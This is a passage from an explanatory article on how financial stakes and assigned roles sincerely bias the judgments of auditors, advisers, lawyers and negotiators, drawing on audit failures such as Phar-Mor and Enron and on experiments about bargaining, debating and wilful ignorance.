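# Unconscious bias from financial stakes in auditors, physicians and paid advisers

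## Honest bias and how it differs from corruption

Auditors, physicians and financial advisers all give judgments that other people rely on, and all of them can earn more from one judgment than from another. Research since the 1990s suggests that many of them favour the judgment that pays them more without noticing that they do. Auditing is the clearest example. An auditor is an outside accountant who examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they present its financial position fairly. Investors and lenders depend on that opinion because the managers who wrote the statements usually want the company to look good. But the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, and can switch to another firm the next year.

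Phar-Mor, once the largest discount drugstore chain in the United States, filed for bankruptcy protection in 1992. It had overstated its earnings by $985 million over three years through inflated inventories and other manipulations, which its auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, had not caught. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein discuss the case in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997). Investors said in court that Coopers & Lybrand had passed over the partner in charge of the audit for extra profit-sharing in 1988 because he sold too few of its services, and that the next year he began selling services to relatives and associates of Phar-Mor's president. A federal jury found Coopers & Lybrand liable for fraud. The three researchers argue, however, that auditors very rarely collude with clients on purpose, and that even a wholly honest auditor in that partner's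 position would tend to find in the client's favour.

A person has a conflict of interest when they owe someone an impartial judgment but gain from a particular verdict. The conflict exists even if every judgment turns out fair. Knowing bias is a statement shifted towards one's interest that the person does not believe, while sincere bias is a judgment shifted towards one's interest that the person believes is correct. Suppose an auditor signs off an inventory at $10 million. Investors lose the same amount either way, but the bias is knowing if the auditor privately thinks the inventory is worth $8 million, and sincere if the auditor believes the $10 million figure but would not have believed it without the fee.

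Sincere bias usually arises from motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that supports the conclusion one wants. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) write that people with a stake dwell on evidence for their preferred conclusion and often examine contrary evidence more closely when they cannot ignore it. They ask whether they can believe a welcome claim, but seldom whether they can disbelieve it. Ethical Systems' research overview, *Conflicts of Interest*, recommends reversing this pattern as a remedy. None of this requires a false statement. An auditor can read every document in the file but demand more of the ones that point to trouble.

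The distinction matters because a fine deters people who know they are shading the truth, but someone who believes the $10 million figure sees no offence to avoid. In 1988, the American accountants' institute had a professional code under which members "shall not knowingly misrepresent facts", a rule that a sincerely biased auditor would think they had obeyed.

American securities law has a similar gap. *Scienter Pleading and Rule 10b-5* (Donelson and Prentice, 2012) traces how the main anti-fraud provision came to depend on the defendant's state of mind. In 1976, in a suit against an auditor, the Supreme Court held that the provision requires intent, not just negligence. Almost all lower courts have also accepted recklessness, though the Supreme Court had not decided that point when the paper was written. Negligence claims under other laws can reach an honest mistake, but the fraud provision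 reaches an honestly biased auditor only if the auditor was careless enough for a court to call it reckless.

### Weighing gain against the risk of exposure

Economists who modelled auditing in the 1980s and 1990s mostly assumed a professional who sees the facts correctly and then decides what to do about them. A clear example is *An Economic Analysis of Auditor Independence* (Antle, Griffin and colleagues, 1997), a report prepared for the accountants' institute, which had its own interest in the answer. The auditors in its model collect information, revise their beliefs, and only then act on their incentives. As an example of how a decision-maker revises beliefs, the report cites Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The theorem states that the probability of an event x given information y is P(x, y) / P(y), the probability of both divided by the probability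 of y. The client's fee is not part of that formula and affects only the last step, when the auditor chooses what to report.

That last step is a comparison, and a simple inequality captures it. Let B be what the auditor expects to earn by keeping the client content. Let q be the probability, on the evidence, that the accounts are materially wrong, p the chance that an error comes to light and the blame reaches the auditor, and L the loss in damages, reputation and other clients if it does. For an auditor who cares only about money, approving doubtful accounts pays when

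B > q × p × L.

In *Accounting For Bad Accounting*, a Multinational Monitor interview published after the collapse of the energy company Enron, Columbia law professor John Coffee said that an audit firm twenty or thirty years earlier might have had a thousand clients, each providing between 0.1 and 1 percent of its revenue. If such a firm knew a client's accounts were false (q = 1) and would lose all its business if exposed, passing them would pay only if the chance of exposure was below 1 in 100 for the largest clients and below 1 in 1,000 for the smallest. Coffee thought a firm would have to be irrational to take that risk.

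Coffee's *Understanding Enron* describes auditors and securities analysts as "reputational intermediaries", who pledge their own good name to vouch for information. Coffee argues that by the time of Enron, auditors' reputations had become worth less to them than their clients, because advisory work had made clients more lucrative and changes in the law had reduced auditors' legal risk. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, earned about $27 million from the audit in its last year and about $28 million more from advising the company, and the advisory work had the potential to grow further. Meanwhile, the Supreme Court had abolished liability for aiding and abetting securities fraud, and a 1995 statute had made auditors harder to sue and cut their usual share of a judgment to roughly 10 to 20 percent.

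Four years before Enron fell, Antle and colleagues used much the same reasoning but reached the opposite forecast, because they argued that L was large. The six largest American firms spent $1.08 billion, before insurance recoveries, on judgments, settlements and legal defence in 1993, or 19.4 percent of their audit and accounting revenue. In 1992 awards and settlements came to $186,000 per partner, against average earnings of $212,000. A firm that sold its independence to one client would also risk its income from all the others. Whether the model predicts that auditors will be lenient therefore depends on the values used and on the assumption that the auditor has estimated q correctly.

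### Bias at the stage of judgment

Bazerman, Loewenstein, Moore and Tetlock challenged the assumption that auditors judge the evidence without bias and that problems arise only in what they report. An earlier article in MIT Sloan Management Review had already made the main point, that bias mostly enters while the auditor is still working out what the evidence means. A financial stake in the client lowers the auditor's estimate of the chance that the accounts are wrong, and with it the weight the auditor gives to the penalty for approving them. Suppose the file supports a 40 percent chance that the accounts are wrong, but an auditor who wants to keep the client sincerely puts it at 2 percent. The penalty then carries a twentieth of the weight it should. If a legislature doubles the penalty, it still carries only a tenth of the weight the original should have had.

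Penalties can still help, because a large enough threat gives the auditor an opposing interest. Moore and colleagues think the best remedy may be a countervailing interest strong enough to make practitioners "painfully self-conscious" about their own work, but they doubt whether lawsuits provide one. An auditor who gives a critical opinion loses a client now, while the lawsuit over a lenient opinion may come years later or never.

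They call this process moral seduction, a gradual build-up of pressure that most professionals do not notice. It also explains how an honest auditor can become dishonest. In their example, an auditor accepts an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. The next year the client goes slightly over the edge, and objecting would mean admitting that last year's decision was doubtful. In the third year the auditor endorses a clear violation in the hope that the client will fix it, and by the fourth the two are working together to hide what they did earlier. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore had made a similar argument in *Harvard Business Review* in 2002. As Martin, an accounting professor, summarizes it, small errors that begin in unconscious bias may grow into conscious corruption. A prosecutor who investigates in the fourth year will find fraud and may conclude that it was fraud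 from the start.

In *Bounded Ethicality as a Psychological Barrier to Recognizing Conflicts of Interest* (2005), Chugh, Bazerman and Banaji take from Herbert Simon the idea that interest can bias judgment without dishonesty. Simon, a theorist of decision-making, observed in 1983 that people who devote much of their lives to an activity come to rate it more highly than they otherwise would. He thought it wrong to call this dishonesty, and thought the bias was perhaps more insidious for that reason. Chugh and her co-authors add that people see themselves as moral, competent and deserving, qualities that would make someone immune to a conflict of interest. They can therefore miss their own conflicts while recognising other people's.

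If financial stakes can bias professionals without their knowledge, their denials are poor evidence that they are unbiased. In 2000, a representative of the accountants' institute told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." An unbiased auditor would say that, but so would a liar or an auditor who was biased without knowing it.

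Documents are not much better evidence of bias. Moore and colleagues describe how the commissioners at those hearings looked for an email or memo that would prove deliberate bias, and how the industry replied that nobody had shown that consulting work had tainted a single audit. Antle and colleagues had earlier found in insurance records that, of 610 claims against the six largest firms, at most three alleged that selling other services had compromised the auditor. The psychologists answer that honest people leave no incriminating memos. That is fair, but there would also be no such memos if there were no bias.

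The psychologists' claims about how common each kind of bias is have less support. Moore and colleagues write that intentional corruption is "probably the exception", but laboratory evidence can only establish that sincere bias occurs, not what share of real audit failures it accounts for. They also concede that the evidence on whether the power to hire and fire auditors harms audits is only indirect. Trends in the field do not easily separate the two accounts either. Coffee cites a count by Arthur Andersen in which the number of companies correcting their published earnings rose from 158 in 1998 to 233 in 2000. Both calculating and sincerely biased auditors would have become more lenient as consulting fees rose. A response to the weaker liability rules alone would favour the calculating account, but the fees and the rules changed over much the same period.

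### Three tests of sincerity

Researchers have therefore looked for situations where someone who believes a slanted judgment would behave differently from someone who only states it.

One way to distinguish honest bias from deliberate misstatement is to pay for accuracy in private. After an auditor has signed off on a figure of $10 million, a researcher asks for a second estimate that the client will never see and that affects no fee, and offers a bonus if it is close to the figure that disinterested experts reached. An auditor who believed $8 million all along now does best by writing $8 million, and would expect to lose the bonus by writing $9.7 million. A bias that survives the bonus is therefore evidence against deliberate misstatement. That evidence is weaker if the bonus is too small to matter, or if the auditor suspects the private answer will get out or doesn't want to contradict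 what they just signed. A bias that shrinks is harder to interpret, because the auditor may have been lying before, or the bonus may have led an honest auditor to check more carefully.

Outside the laboratory, researchers can look at what people do with their own money. If a financial adviser sells clients an expensive fund and holds the same fund in a personal pension, that is strong evidence of sincerity when the sums are large and nobody is watching. The evidence is weaker if the employer gives staff a discount or expects them to hold the product. It also doesn't show where the belief came from. The commission may have produced it, the firm may have hired someone who already held it, or the adviser may just be bad at choosing funds. An adviser who does not hold the fund is not necessarily dishonest, since a client of seventy and an adviser of thirty can sensibly own different investments.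 The test suits auditors less well, because an auditor who bought shares in a client to show confidence in its accounts would acquire a second conflict of interest.

The remaining test varies when people learn which verdict will benefit them. Two groups study the same evidence, but one learns this before reading and the other afterwards. Someone who forms an honest view and then misreports it can do so equally well in either group. If the bias is much larger among those who knew their interest beforehand, the interest has probably affected how they read and remembered the evidence. Random assignment also lets this test show cause and effect, unlike the test of people's own money. But a calculating person could also use the early knowledge to collect better excuses while reading. If timing makes no difference, people aren't necessarily lying, since they can honestly reweigh in memory what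 they have already read. The test seldom occurs naturally in professional work, because an auditor, for example, knows who is paying before opening the file.

Passing all three tests would show that a judgment is sincere, but not that any bias in it is unconscious. The article in MIT Sloan Management Review treats a bias that persists despite payment for accuracy, in people who deny having it, as a clear demonstration that the bias is unconscious. But payment tests what people believe when they answer, not whether they were aware of how they came to believe it. Chugh and colleagues define an implicit mental process as an automatic one of which the decision-maker is unaware. That is a much stronger claim than sincerity, and they based it partly on research into priming, the effect of cues that people do not notice. Several well-known priming results from those years later failed to replicate,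 but sincere bias does not depend on them. An auditor may knowingly skip a warehouse visit because they suspect it will bring bad news, yet honestly believe by the time they sign that all the stock is there.

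## How taking a side changes judgments of fact and fairness

In the laboratory, unlike in an ordinary audit, researchers can control when people learn which side they are on. The best-known experiment of this kind uses a real Texas lawsuit and began as an attempt to explain why people go to court. The costs and risks of a trial should push both sides to settle. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) cites a study of asbestos suits which found that only 37 cents of every dollar the two sides spent reached the plaintiffs. Babcock and colleagues' explanation for why people still go to court was that each side sincerely overrates its own case.

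### The Texas injury case

*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a set of lecture notes (Autor, 2006), describes an experiment based on a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist hit by a car sues the driver for $100,000. One participant played the plaintiff and another the defendant. Both knew they were reading the same 27 pages of testimony and that a Texas judge had already ruled on it. Before bargaining, each wrote down a guess at the judge's award and the settlement they thought a neutral third party would consider fair. A guess within $5,000 of the actual award earned a $1 bonus.

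The pair then had 30 minutes to settle. The defendant started with $10, and each dollar stood for $10,000 of the claim. Every five minutes both sides submitted a bid. If the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint, and if not, each side lost $5,000 in legal fees. Pairs who never agreed had to accept the judge's award of $30,560 and pay total fees of $25,000 each. That left the plaintiff with 56 cents and the defendant with $4.44, so half of the $10 had gone to legal fees. If they had settled at the judge's figure in the first round, the plaintiff would have kept $3.06 and the defendant $6.94.

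People often turned down bargains of this kind. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) explain in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* that negotiators may reject the settlement that would serve them best if they think it is unfair compared with what the other side gets. If each side's idea of fairness favors that side, two people who want only a fair deal can fail to agree on one.

Plaintiffs and defendants differed widely in their judgments of the same case. In a 1993 trial experiment with 160 participants, run by the same four researchers as the 1995 one, plaintiffs' predictions of the award were on average $14,527 higher than defendants', and the settlements they considered fair were $17,710 higher (reported in Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021, *Self-Persuasion*). Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, ran the Texas case again with 98 business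 students, whose winnings counted towards a course grade. Some pairs first listed the weaknesses of their own case. Among the 26 pairs who did not, plaintiffs' predictions exceeded defendants' by an average of $21,783, more than two thirds of the actual award, and 35 percent failed to settle. Across all 49 pairs, the average gap in predictions was $6,562 for pairs who settled and $41,800 for those who did not.

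These figures alone do not show that biased predictions cause settlements to fail, because combativeness might lead a person both to inflate the claim and to refuse to compromise.

### Learning the role before or after reading

The 1995 experiment addressed this problem by varying when participants learned their roles. Some knew from the start whether they were plaintiff or defendant. Others learned their role just before bargaining began, after they had read the case and written down both estimates. Both groups then bargained with the same payoffs, legal fees and reasons to bluff.

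Pairs who learned their roles early settled less often. Autor adds that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the researchers controlled for the difference between the two sides' perceptions. Learning their roles early therefore seems to have made people less likely to settle by changing what they believed about the case. That is hard to explain if plaintiffs and defendants were only posturing.

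It is less clear that the bias entered during reading. The late group wrote down their estimates before they had a side, so those estimates could not favour one. They may have bargained more reasonably because they had read the file evenly, or because they had already written down an unbiased number and were reluctant to abandon it. Autor's version of the hypothesis includes both ideas, since it says that processing information in a biased way is easier than changing an unbiased estimate after making it. Paese and Yonker (2001), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Egocentric Fairness Judgments in Negotiation*, argued that it was impossible to tell from the experiments up to then how much of the bias came from selective encoding, the uneven uptake of background information.

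Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their role early were again less likely to settle, but the effect was much smaller than in 1995. A Bayesian analysis in the paper found no effect more credible than an effect of the original size. They still call the replication successful, which seems generous for the effect on settlement, but the effect on beliefs replicated better. Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that early knowledge widened the gap between the two sides' ideas of a fair settlement by 1.09 standard deviations in the original and 0.65 in the replication. It widened the gap between their predictions of the judge's award by 0.93 and 0.39.

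Autor also lists inexperience and low stakes among the reasons these results may not carry over to real disputes. The participants were students, and a professional might have learned to discount their own side's story. *Creating Convergence* replies that experience helps only if negotiators discover the bias and discovering it reduces it. They could discover it only by going to trial repeatedly and doing worse than expected, and a lawyer who keeps losing can blame unfair judges. This argument is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that experience fails to reduce the bias.

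### Comparison districts in teachers' pay talks

Some evidence on experienced negotiators comes from Pennsylvania, where school boards and teachers' unions bargain over pay partly by citing salaries in similar districts nearby. *Choosing the Wrong Pond* (Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein, 1996) combined a survey of both sides with field data on their contract negotiations. According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, the researchers wrote to every school board president and teachers' union head in the state and asked for a fair list of comparable towns. Board presidents consistently listed towns with low teacher salaries.

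The researchers predicted that districts on the unions' lists would pay more than those on the boards' lists, and that strikes would be more common where the two lists differed most in pay. The data supported both predictions. The participants were negotiating real contracts, and a strike costs both sides far more than the few dollars at stake in a laboratory experiment.

But these negotiators were not randomly assigned to their sides. A union may elect someone who already thinks its teachers are underpaid, in which case taking the side did not create the belief. The link with strikes could also run backwards, since a history of bitter strikes may produce negotiators who disagree more, including about which towns resemble their own. Autor suggests that the lists might also have been strategic. A union head who has cited the same well-paid towns in bargaining for years might repeat them to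 a researcher without believing they are the best comparison. The study therefore shows that the pattern exists among professionals, but it is weak evidence on whether taking a side caused it or whether the negotiators believed their own lists.

### Debaters who draw their side by lot

Competitive debating lets researchers study the effects of random assignment in a setting they did not create. At the tournaments that Schwardmann and colleagues studied, two teams argue for a proposal, called the motion, and two argue against it. The organisers assign sides publicly and at random, so debaters know that the side they are given is not evidence of the merits of the case. They have 15 minutes to prepare and may not research the topic.

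The researchers surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four competitions, two held in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021, covering 19 motions. Debaters answered questions after preparing but before speaking, and again after the hour-long debate. They estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true, each chosen because it would help one side if true. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, for example, one statement was that more than 35 percent of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Debaters also estimated the chance that their motion's supporters would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms, which measures confidence in the case rather than in their own speaking. Finally, they divided up to 10 euros between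 a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

| Measure | Gap between the sides before the debate | Gap after the debate | Size before the debate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in convenient facts | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 points | 0.26 |
| Confidence in the case | 5.9 points (6.9 online) | 7.9 points (online only) | 0.23 |
| Charity choice, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 steps, not significant | 0.20 steps | 0.05 |

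The two sides had given the same answers on average before they knew the motions. After fifteen minutes of preparation, they differed in both factual beliefs and confidence, and an hour of hearing the other side did not reliably close the gap. Averaged over the three measures, the effect was about 21 percent of the average effect in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies may have used unusually divisive topics, or that journals may have favoured large results. The effect also varied considerably between debates. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average.

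To encourage honest answers, the researchers paid for accuracy with a chance at a prize. Suppose a debater thinks a statement has probability p of being true but reports q. The chance of winning is 1 minus the squared difference between the report and the truth, with the truth counted as 1 or 0. On average this comes to

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The last term is smallest when q equals p, so an honest report gives the best chance. In the online tournaments, the prize was either 5 or 50 euros, and the larger prize did not significantly reduce the bias on either measure.

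This is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks, because the formula's penalty for small exaggerations is tiny. A debater who believed 50 percent and reported 57 percent would reduce their chance of winning by (0.07)², or about half a percentage point. On a 50-euro prize that is worth about 25 cents, and the researchers paid out on only a random selection of the answers. Better evidence comes from the second day of the online tournaments, when debaters again answered factual questions about all five motions from the earlier rounds. By then they had argued about other topics and had little reason to keep pretending, yet the gap was still about 80 percent as large as it had been just after the debates.

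The gap in factual beliefs was about 10 points among debaters with fewer years of experience than the median, but about 4 among the more experienced. The gap in confidence was about 6 points in both groups. This does not prove that practice reduces bias, since people who see facts more evenly may be more likely to stay in debating. The tournament judges, mostly experienced debaters themselves, were aware of this bias. When asked to predict the online results, they expected a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs, compared with the actual 7.8, and came within a point on confidence.

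### Lawyers and law students

Debaters are mostly students too, though unusually practised at arguing. Lawyers argue for a living, and they are taught that they can represent a client and still judge the case impartially. Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020), in *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, tested that assumption in ten experiments with 3,104 participants, publishing their plans in advance for six of them. In the first experiment, they told participants that the study was about how well people can ignore images relevant to a goal, which would have made the real question harder to guess. They concluded that advocacy automatically influences belief, in lawyers as well as novices. "Automatic" here means that advocates cannot simply switch the bias off, though they may still know it is there, as the debating judges did.

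Spamann (2020), in *Extension*, studied law students who were randomly assigned to represent one side of a legal argument in a classroom exercise. Within 40 minutes of learning their side, they predicted significantly better results for it than students on the other side did. The bias did not change when students were reminded that prediction requires a more neutral view than advocacy. Men and women were equally biased and equally confident. The exercise was originally for teaching, so it resembles ordinary legal training more than most experiments do, but its participants had not yet practised law.

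Evidence from lawyers' own cases is more realistic but harder to interpret. Goodman-Delahunty (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked a broad national sample of American lawyers to estimate their chances of achieving their goals in real cases. Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025) summarises research that compared such forecasts with outcomes. It reports that lawyers were overconfident and that years of experience had no measurable effect on accuracy, which counts against the idea that practice cures the problem. But lawyers aren't randomly assigned to clients, and they may have overrated their own skill rather than their client's case, so overconfidence alone doesn't show that taking a side biased them.

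Being on a side also seems to affect people's judgment when they aren't paid for a particular verdict. In the Texas case, the effect of taking a side can't be separated from the effect of money, because a plaintiff gained from every extra dollar of the settlement. Debaters and law students earned nothing if a fact that helped their side was true, though debaters did want to win. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) describes an experiment by Simon, Stenstrom and Read that comes closer to the position of a supposedly neutral professional. Participants acted for either the university or the student in investigating an alleged case of cheating, and were told to be fair and objective. Their judgments still leaned towards the side they had been given, and they came to want that side to win. In a follow-up study by the same team, the more strongly people wanted their side to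 win, the more biased their judgments were.

### How a side becomes a belief

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for how a role changes what people believe. People may search mainly for arguments on their own side, weigh and remember the evidence unevenly, or convince themselves because a convinced speaker is more convincing. These can operate together, and the data support the first two better than the third.

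While preparing, debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, on average. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this one-sided search explains 14 percent of the shift in factual beliefs, 44 percent of the shift in confidence and 58 percent of the shift in charity choices, though the shift in charity choices was small. Debaters evidently did not correct enough for the way they had searched. Someone who has spent 15 minutes looking for reasons to support a motion should expect to find more of them, and should not take the longer list as a sign that the motion is right. However, the estimates rely on debaters' own counts of their arguments, and debaters who already believed in the motion might have found supporting arguments easier to think of.

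Most of the shift in factual beliefs must have had another cause, and uneven weighing of the arguments is a good candidate. After bargaining over the Texas case, participants rated how important a judge would consider 16 arguments, eight for each side. Hippel and Hoeppner found that self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of early role knowledge on settlement in their replication, although that effect was small and uncertain. In their 1997 review, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein, two of the original researchers, also attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. Memory appears to play some part too, since Thompson and Loewenstein found that people in a bargaining experiment recalled the facts asymmetrically. In the cheating case, participants' views of the evidence shifted to fit the verdict they were moving towards,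 which psychologists call a coherence shift. A witness who seemed unreliable at first may come to seem honest only because the other evidence now supports the same conclusion.

The third route comes from von Hippel and Trivers's theory that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. A speaker who believes the message has no doubts to hide and so shows fewer signs of insincerity. If they are right, debaters should do better when they happen to draw a side they already agree with. Schwardmann and colleagues found higher speaking scores for such debaters, but the difference was only marginally significant. An earlier laboratory experiment by Schwardmann and van der Weele, with 688 participants, fits the theory better. People who knew they would have to persuade others that they had done well on an intelligence test rated their own performance about 0.31 standard deviations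 higher. This shows that the prospect of persuading others can change a belief, but the belief was about the participants themselves and not about a case or a set of accounts.

The debates also suggest that people can learn from opposing arguments when they have no side to defend. The gap in factual beliefs produced by political leanings fell from 4.6 points before the debates to 1.4 afterwards. The gap between the assigned sides fell less, from 7.2 points to 5.1, and that drop was not statistically significant. Debaters could list more opposing arguments after the debate than before it, so they had not ignored their opponents. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that political disagreement faded because many people were arguing against their own politics, while the debate kept reinforcing the side they were assigned.

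Auditors rarely have to argue a client's case to an audience, so they would be less likely than lawyers to persuade themselves in order to persuade others. But they can still search for and weigh evidence unevenly, because that requires only a conclusion they would prefer to reach.

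## Why ambiguity lets financial bias in

A preference can sway an honest judgment only where the facts or the rules leave some doubt. An adviser who earns a commission on the plainly worse of two funds can hardly miss the harm to a client who buys it. If the funds are hard to compare, the same adviser can recommend the one that pays the commission and still feel fair. Uncertainty that lets people act selfishly and still think themselves fair is called moral wiggle room. The term comes from *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), a study of whether the generosity people show in experiments reflects real concern for others.

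### Choosing not to know

Dana and colleagues used a version of the dictator game, in which one player alone decides what both players receive. The decision-maker chose option A or B, and the recipient's payoff depended on both that choice and whether the two players' interests conflicted.

| Option | Decision-maker receives | Recipient receives if interests conflict | Recipient receives if interests agree |
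|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

In the baseline, decision-makers knew that their interests conflicted with the recipient's, and 74 percent chose the fair option, B, giving up $1 so that a stranger would get $4 more. In the hidden version, their interests were equally likely to conflict or agree, and they could click a button to find out for free. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 44 percent chose without clicking, and 86 percent of those took A. Among people who clicked and found a conflict, only 25 percent took A. Across everyone whose interests conflicted, whether or not they had clicked, 37 percent chose B, half the baseline figure, according to a comparison in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009), a replication with the same main title as the original study.

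Once someone has decided not to click, A is a reasonable choice, because the recipient gets $3 on average from either option and A pays the decision-maker $1 more. Any selfishness lies in the earlier decision not to click. A person who would give up $1 to bring a stranger $4 ought to click, because clicking is free and might reveal that A does no harm.

Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair in the baseline mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Spiekermann describes another explanation from his work with Weiss, which is that some people may think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help. They would be following a lenient rule rather than pretending to care. But that rule is very convenient, because it excuses them from finding out whether a sacrifice would help, and Spiekermann also argues that people have a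 duty to find out when doing so is easy and the answer matters morally.

Larson and Capra wondered whether the button itself had caused the result, since clicking it takes effort and delays payment, while staying ignorant requires no action. They replaced it with two folders, one showing the recipient's payoffs and one concealing them, so that either choice took the same effort. The researchers could not tell who had chosen what. Fair choices still fell from 78 percent to 22 percent, and 53 percent of decision-makers opened the folder that concealed the payoffs. Only 54 students took part, half of them as recipients, so the percentages are rough.

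Researchers call this behaviour wilful ignorance, which means avoiding easily available information about how one's choices affect others. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, provides the best estimate of its size. On average, 40 percent avoided the information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people received it automatically. A similar share stayed ignorant in the original experiment, but its 37-point fall in fairness was more than twice the average.

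Ignorance rates also vary widely around the average. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, found rates from 16 to 73 percent across 14 articles that used the same game. Some studies, including ones with Norwegian participants and ones involving donations, found no effect. Small changes in wording or screen layout can also change the rate considerably, and Grossman and Hua say researchers do not yet understand why. Serra-Garcia and Szech (2019) found some evidence that the behaviour extends beyond a single game, as people who stayed ignorant in their experiment were also more likely to do so in another moral decision.

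Some people fail to look at information for reasons other than protecting a flattering view of themselves. *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (Exley and Kessler, 2023) reports six studies with 6,421 people and includes a control condition that gave the decision-maker's payment to a third person. Decision-makers in that condition could not gain from acting selfishly, so they needed no excuse. Still, 41 to 56 percent did not look, compared with 62 to 73 percent when their own money was at stake. By this measure, concern for self-image explains only 14 to 34 percent of the avoidance. Much of the rest seems to come from inattention, confusion or laziness. In one study, making people actively choose whether to see the information cut avoidance from 65 to 21 percent.

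Still, Grossman and Hua note that people readily look when ignorance would not excuse a selfish choice, which is hard to explain by laziness alone. In the meta-analysis, people who chose to learn the consequences were 7 percentage points more likely to be generous than people who were simply told (Medical Xpress, 2023). Shalvi, one of the researchers, took this as support for the self-image explanation, but the same gap would also appear if people who care little about others don't bother to look.

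### Doubt about the odds and about what is fair

Professionals often cannot avoid the relevant information, because reading it is their job, but they have latitude in how they interpret it. Haisley and Weber (2010), in *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, gave decision-makers a choice between a fairly equal split and an unfair one, which was less generous and paid the recipient through a lottery. Sometimes decision-makers knew that the odds were 50 percent, and sometimes the odds were ambiguous. They chose the unfair option more often when the odds were ambiguous, even though people usually dislike ambiguous odds and concern for the recipient should have made that option less attractive. They took a favourable view of the ambiguity when it justified what they wanted to do.

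*Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness* (Haisley and Weber, 2005), an earlier version of the study, adds evidence that the bias was sincere. Decision-makers kept their favorable view of the ambiguous odds even when they could earn money for accuracy. But the bias disappeared when they were constrained by a less favorable attitude to ambiguity that they had expressed earlier, when they had no stake. The finding may not be fully robust, however. An undergraduate thesis by Muharam cites a 2018 study by Garcia, Massoni and Villeval that did not reproduce the difference between ambiguous and known odds.

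People can also disagree about which rule applies, and Spiekermann describes two experiments on this kind of doubt. In the first, by Konow (2000), pairs of people each stuffed ten envelopes. One earned 55 to 75 cents per envelope and the other 25 to 45 cents, and everyone knew the rates were arbitrary. The better-paid person then divided the pooled earnings and kept 59 percent on average. In an unannounced second task, the same people divided money between two strangers who had the same unequal rates. They gave more to the stranger with the higher rate, even though they had nothing to gain. People who did only this second task split the money equally.

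Konow's second task is good evidence that the bias was sincere, because decision-makers still believed that people with higher rates deserved more after their reason for believing it was gone. Among decision-makers whose choices fitted the theory, 39 percent showed the bias. Spiekermann concedes that some of them may have identified with the stranger who resembled them.

In the other experiment, by Bicchieri and Chavez (2013), one person proposed how to split $10 with another. The proposer could offer an equal split, keep $8, or let a coin toss decide between those splits. Proposers stood to gain from the toss, and 81 percent of them called it fair, compared with 51 percent of receivers. Proposers also guessed that 76 percent of receivers would find it fair. Almost everyone agreed that an equal split was fair and an $8 to $2 split was not, so the two sides disagreed mainly about the coin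 toss, whose fairness was open to argument.

### When advisers learn what pays them

*Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) tested these ideas in a setting closer to professional advice. Advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission that depended on the recommendation. Some learned which investment paid them before evaluating the two, and others only after they had privately evaluated both. Advisers who learned about the commission before evaluating the investments gave more biased advice, so timing mattered here as it did with roles in the Texas injury case.

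Learning about the commission early also changed advisers' beliefs about the investments and their preferences between them, which suggests that they were not just hiding an honest opinion from the client. Gneezy and colleagues then reduced the justifications available for recommending the investment that earned the commission. Advice was still biased when minimal justifications remained, but not when there were none, so advisers apparently needed at least a weak excuse to favour the commission.

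Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2020), in *Cognitive Flexibility or Moral Commitment?*, measured the timing effect in a related experiment where advisers recommended product A or product B. Each product was an urn of five balls, and the client would draw one ball from the chosen urn. Product A had three balls worth $2 and two worth nothing, for an average of $1.20. Product B was equally likely to be good, with four $2 balls, or bad, with two. The adviser saw one ball drawn from B and earned 15 cents for recommending whichever product carried the commission.

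The honest recommendation follows from Bayes' theorem. A bad urn produces a worthless ball three times in five and a good urn once in five, so a worthless ball raises the probability that B is bad from 50 to 75 percent. B is then worth

0.75 × $0.80 + 0.25 × $1.60 = $1.00

on average, 20 cents less than A. A $2 ball makes B worth about $1.33, which is better than A. The adviser has a conflict of interest if the ball favours one product and the commission the other.

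When the ball and the commission favoured different products, 79 percent of advisers who learned of the commission first recommended the product that paid them, compared with 62 percent of those who saw the ball first. When both favoured the same product, the order made no significant difference (89 and 86 percent). The order mattered only when advisers had something to rationalise, which rules out a general effect of order on advice. Showing both pieces of information together biased advice about as much as showing the commission first.

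Unlike the participants in the Texas case who learned their role late, these advisers wrote nothing down before recommending a product. They saw the ball on one screen and learned of the commission on the next, and even that short interval reduced the bias by 17 points.

### Advisers who choose what to see first

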